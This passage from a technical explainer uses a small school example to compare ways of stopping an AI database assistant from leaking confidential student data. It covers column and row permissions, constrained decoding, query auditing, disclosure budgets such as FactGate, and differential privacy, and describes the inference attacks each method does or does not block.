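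However, the administrator has to choose and check each statistic beforehand. A view showing the average score of students with a disability would reveal both names, since Chloe and Gus are the only pair whose scores average 60. The administrator also has to look for other columns that carry the same information. If the table had a column for exam length, and only Chloe and Gus had extra time, staff could identify them without mentioning disability.

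### Filtering rows

Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query on that table. The obvious condition for the school, "disability IS NULL", would reveal who has a recorded disability, because staff who know the two classes would notice that Chloe and Gus were missing from every list.

A more sensible condition limits teachers to their own classes. The class 2 teacher would then learn nothing about Chloe, but could still find Gus by running a complement query on class 2. The filter reduces how many students one user can expose.

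### Whose permissions the database checks

Neither control can distinguish between users if everyone's questions arrive through one shared account. The program can instead open a separate connection for each user, or log in once and switch to the user's role before each query. If it switches roles, it must block any generated SQL that switches back. The program also shouldn't log in as the table's owner, because PostgreSQL exempts owners from row-level security unless an administrator changes that setting.

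Stored answers can bypass these checks. Suppose the assistant saves a report prepared for the head teacher and later reuses it for a teaching assistant. The reuse sends no query to the database, so the database has nothing to check. In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, Sangaraju and Vissa (2026) measured leakage of 18.8% to 25.5% between departments when agents shared stored results in this way. Their remedy records the columns behind each result and returns it only to users who may read all of them. This removed the leakage and preserved about 82% of the reuse, but it needs nearly complete records and, like column permissions, can miss a secret that another column reveals.

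### Permissions for how a query uses a column

Ordinary column permissions make no distinction between displaying a value and counting it. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, let the data owner choose among four settings for each column:

- Public columns may appear anywhere.
- Condition-only columns may appear only in filters and join conditions.
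- Aggregate-only columns may appear only inside a count, sum or average.
- Hidden columns may not appear at all.

Their software enforces the settings while the model writes the query. Wherever a column name could come next, it works out which part of the query the model is writing and sets the probability of every forbidden column to zero. If no permitted column remains, it refuses.

None of the queries that three open models generated with this method broke a setting. When the same models only had instructions to follow, they broke the settings in 1.7% to 40.9% of cases on one of the tests. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. A query can also obey the settings and still be wrong. On questions that the settings allowed, the largest model returned the right result 48.2% of the time on one test and 18.2% on a harder one.

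The table applies the four settings to the school's disability column, with all the other columns public:

| Setting | Names with no disability on record | COUNT(disability) for the school | COUNT(disability) for each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Condition-only | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Aggregate-only | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hidden | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

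None of these fits the school's rule. Aggregate-only, which seems closest, still allows a single query to group the students by name and count the disabilities in each group, which returns 1 for Chloe and Gus and 0 for everyone else. Condition-only also fails, because it allows a query to filter for students who have a disability. Miyamoto and colleagues guarantee that each query uses columns in permitted ways, which is narrower than guaranteeing that a pairing stays secret.

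In *Data Flow Control*, Summers and Eugene Wu (2026; not the Wu who built FactGate) go further by checking which records contribute to each row of a result. Their software, Passant, rewrites a query so that the database tests a rule as it computes the answer. This adds almost no running time in five database systems.

Suppose the school moved disabilities to a table of their own, with one row per student, and required every row of a result to draw on at least three rows of that table. This would block both the count for each name and the list of names with no disability, because each name draws on only one row. But the user could still ask for COUNT(disability) in class 1, which draws on four rows and gives 1, and then for the same count among the boys in class 1, which draws on three rows and gives 0. The difference reveals that Chloe, the only other student in the class, has a disability.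 Summers and Wu leave rules that span several queries to future work.

### Auditing totals

Query auditing compares a new question with the answers already given. Suppose again that the school keeps individual scores confidential but releases totals. A program can write each total as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every student it includes:

```
                Adam Ben Chloe Dev Ella Finn Gus Hana   total
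class 1           1   1    1    1   0    0    0   0      303
class 1 boys      1   1    0    1   0    0    0   0      245
difference        0   0    1    0   0    0    0   0       58
```

Subtracting the rows leaves a single 1, in Chloe's column, and subtracting the totals gives her score. More generally, the answers expose a student if the user can multiply the rows by some numbers and add them up to get a 1 for that student and a 0 for everyone else:

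```
c₁ × row₁ + c₂ × row₂ + … = (0, …, 0, 1, 0, …, 0)
```

Before answering, the auditing program adds the new row to the earlier ones and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to test for such a combination. If it finds one, it refuses to answer. At the school, a user can get the total for class 1 or the total for its boys, but not both.

This also stops the attack that defeated a minimum group size of four, in which the user asked for the total of class 1, and then for the total of Ella, Finn, Gus and each member of class 1 in turn. Any four of those five totals expose nobody. The fifth would expose Chloe and her three classmates, so the program would refuse it, whatever the order of the questions and however many filler questions came between them.

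The protection limits how much a user can learn. With eight students, the program can give at most seven totals that can't be calculated from one another. After that, it can answer only questions whose answers the user could already work out. A user who begins with idle questions may reach that limit before asking for the totals they need.

The program also needs a record of what the user already knows. The two girls in class 2 have a total score of 146, which doesn't expose either girl's score under the test above. But a teacher who marked Hana's paper and remembers her 69 can subtract it to get Ella's 77. To prevent this, someone would have to enter Hana's score in the record as an answer the teacher already has.

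The linear test is too weak for counts of students with disabilities. The three counts that identified Chloe earlier were two in the whole school, two among students who scored below 70, and one in class 1. No weighted sum of these counts isolates her, so the auditing program would allow all three. The user can still identify her because each student counts as either 0 or 1. A program can take this into account by checking every possible set of students, but this is practical only for a small table.

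### When a refusal gives the answer away

The test for totals never uses the scores, but a designer may be tempted to use them in tests for other kinds of question. Suppose staff may also ask for the highest score in a group, and a user learns that the highest in class 1 is 90. The user then asks for the highest score among Adam, Ben and Chloe.

The true answer is 81, which would show that Dev has the 90. A program that checks the scores therefore refuses to answer. But if Adam, Ben or Chloe had also scored 90, the program would have answered 90, because that wouldn't show who had the score. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that Dev alone scored 90.

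In *Simulatable Auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a way to avoid this. The program must decide whether to answer using only the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the user already has. The user could then run the same test and predict the refusal, so the user learns nothing from it. In the example, the program would refuse even if Adam had the 90, because an answer might expose Dev.

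Simulatable auditing therefore refuses some questions that would have been harmless. With a strict definition of harm, it can refuse nearly everything. If scores run from 0 to 100, a total of 300 for three students would reveal that all three had full marks. Any group of three could have that total, so a program that ruled out every possible exposure would have to refuse to give the total for any group of three. Kenthapadi and colleagues also offered a looser standard, which allows an answer if it is unlikely to greatly change what the user can infer about any one value.

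A history-aware check that never receives the rows has the same useful property.

### A disclosure budget

A disclosure budget limits how much distinct data a user or task may obtain in total. Wu built FactGate, a program between an AI agent and a database, to enforce three such budgets. A person approves a task and its limits, and FactGate counts three kinds of item, which it calls facts:

- Result facts are the distinct values that the queries return.
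- Dependency facts are the distinct rows and values that the database used to produce those results, including values in filters.
- Outcome facts are the distinct filter conditions, plus one for each different query that succeeds.

FactGate runs each query, counts the new facts in the result, and returns the result only if those facts would not exceed any of the limits. Each item counts against the result budget only once, even if an agent repeats a query or splits a list into pages. Subtasks draw on the same budgets as the task that created them.

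Counting distinct items works better than counting queries or rows. Wu ran the same 100 queries in three orders under different kinds of limit. Limits on queries or rows eventually let through all 18 dependency facts in every order, while the three budgets together never let through more than 12.

Applying these rules to the complement query shows the weakness of the approach. FactGate's query language has no IS NULL condition, so assume that the school writes "none" for students without a disability. Between the two halves of the attack, the user asks a permitted question about how many students have each disability:

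| Question | New result facts | New dependency facts | New outcome facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of all students | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Number of students with each entry | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Names of students with the entry "none" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last question completes the attack but adds nothing to two of the budgets, because its six names were already in the full list and the database had already used every disability value for the counts. The two outcome facts it adds are the new condition and the new query, and any harmless question with a new condition would add the same number.

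Without the question about counts, the last question would add six dependency facts, one for each disability value it reads. If a task needs only class lists, a school could set a dependency limit of 16. This would leave no room for disability values, so FactGate would refuse the shorter list. The school loses this protection if the task legitimately needs statistics about disability.

Wu says that FactGate limits the data it releases but not what users can infer from it. If scores were confidential, a user could find Chloe's by asking whether it was above successive thresholds. This would take seven questions, each using two outcome facts, for a total of 14, far below the default limit of 128. A limit of six would stop the user after three questions, with about 13 possible scores left, but it would also allow an honest user very few questions.

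Refusals also reveal information, because each one shows that a query's new facts exceeded the remaining allowance. FactGate limits the number of attempts for this reason, but Wu does not claim that it meets the standard for simulatable auditing. The time taken to refuse could also reveal information, since FactGate has to run some queries before it can decide.

The current version handles only some ordinary questions. It accepted 22 of 40 new queries written by a language model (55%). It doesn't support subqueries, OR conditions and several kinds of join, among other features. In a separate test with 28 harmless reporting queries, it rejected five for policy reasons or unsupported features, and a preset budget blocked one more.

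Queries through FactGate took 21.8 to 144 times as long as direct queries. The query with the highest ratio slowed from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds, a delay that few people would notice in a chat. The slowest query took 3.8 seconds instead of 0.17. Wu measured these times on a single laptop and considers delays of several seconds better suited to batch work than to conversation.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits inference itself. The database adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one student's record were different. For two tables D and D′ that differ in one student's record, and any set S of possible answers, the method must satisfy:

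```
P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′)
```

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise and less information about any one student.

One student can change a count by at most 1. The database can satisfy the definition by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. Such noise has variance 2/ε². If the user subtracts one noisy count from another, the two independent errors add up:

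```
variance of the difference = 2/ε² + 2/ε² = 4/ε²
standard deviation         = 2/ε
```

The two counts that exposed Chloe despite a minimum group size were three boys in class 1 and four students there who are boys or have a disability. The difference of 1 between the true counts reveals her disability. With ε = 1 for each count, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2, so the user can't reliably tell a true difference of 1 from 0.

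The definition also limits what a user could learn from a better calculation. Chloe's disability affects only the count that mentions disability, so the noisy answers can change the odds that she has one by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A user who was 50% sure that she has a disability could become at most 73% sure, or 52.5% with ε = 0.1. Unlike the auditing program, the database doesn't need a record of what the user already knew.

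Each further answer weakens the guarantee. If the database answers m questions at ε each, the total privacy loss is mε. If it adds fresh noise each time, a user can ask the same question 100 times and average the replies, which cuts the error to a tenth. Dinur and Nissim's result shows more generally that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database that answers unlimited questions with small errors, so a system has to limit the total ε.

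It can make that total last longer by reusing earlier noisy answers. Wu reran the tests of DProvDB, a system that does this for overlapping questions. With the same total, DProvDB answered up to 571 range counts, compared with 35 for a simple method.

### Why noise suits totals and not names

Noise matters least in statistics about large groups. One student can change a total score by up to 100 points, so the noise has to be 100 times larger than for a count. With ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 141, almost half of class 1's total of 303. In a district with 50,000 similar students, the total would be about 3.7 million, and the same noise would hardly matter.

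A database can protect a total by changing it slightly, but to protect the list of students without a disability, it would have to include some students who have one and leave out others who do not. With ε = 1, it could report each student's status correctly at most 73% of the time. About two of the eight students would be classified wrongly, so nobody could use the list to plan exam arrangements. The school would have to give exact lists only to the staff who need them and offer noisy statistics to others.

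Liu and colleagues included differential privacy in their comparison with SafeNLIDB and reported that it answered 0% of safe questions correctly, which they attributed to the noise it adds. But they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true result exactly, so almost any noisy answer would fail, even 40,001 when the true count is 40,000.

They also measured the average size of the error, which gives a fairer picture. When they supplied the correct SQL, the average error was about 10 with ε = 0.1 and about 1 with ε = 1, as expected for Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. An error of 1 would make a count of two students useless but would barely affect a count of 40,000.

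Liu and colleagues' error figures are less useful for comparing differential privacy's noise with SafeNLIDB. When a model wrote the wrong query, they replaced its actual error with an amount based on the noise. The trained Llama's reported error on *SecureSQL* therefore fell from 10.43 to 1.04 as ε rose, even though the trained model adds no noise. Differential privacy's near-100% security score is an ideal they assumed, not a result of running attacks.

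### Several sessions, several accounts

Permissions, row filters, the four column settings and Passant's rules apply to each query separately, so they need no record of earlier queries. A user barred from reading the disability column still can't read it in a new conversation. Auditing, disclosure budgets and differential privacy depend on a record of earlier answers, so the designer has to decide which answers belong in the same record.

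A separate record for each conversation doesn't reveal when a user splits a complement query between two conversations. A record attached to the user's account does, provided the program can identify the user. FactGate attaches its record to an approved task. If the same person gets approval for another task, the new task starts with new budgets, and the two tasks together can release twice as much. Wu relies on the people who approve tasks to notice this.

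The table may also change between sessions. The school's total score is 596. If Chloe left and a user asked for the total again, the answer would be 538, and the difference would be her score. An auditing program can catch this if it keeps the earlier row and compares it with the new one. FactGate counts facts separately for each copy of the data, so it would not connect the two answers if the user made the later request in a new task on an updated copy.

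If the database keeps a separate record of questions for each account, two teaching assistants can get around it by asking one question each and comparing answers. To prevent this, the database would have to treat all staff as one user. The whole school could then get only seven independent totals about the eight students, and one teacher's questions could block another's. With differential privacy, all staff would share one total ε. The database should at least give all users the same noisy answer to the same question, so that a group can't average away the noise.

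Even permissions can fail when two people with different access combine what they read. One may be allowed to read class lists, and the other the list of students who need no special exam arrangements. Each stays within their own permissions, but together they have both lists needed for the complement query, which reveals the students who do need arrangements.

A school that expects that staff will share answers with each other can publish one fixed set of statistics, such as the view with the number of students for each disability. Staff then get the same numbers however many accounts or sessions they use. They would no longer be able to ask new questions about disability, but could still use the assistant for class lists and scores.
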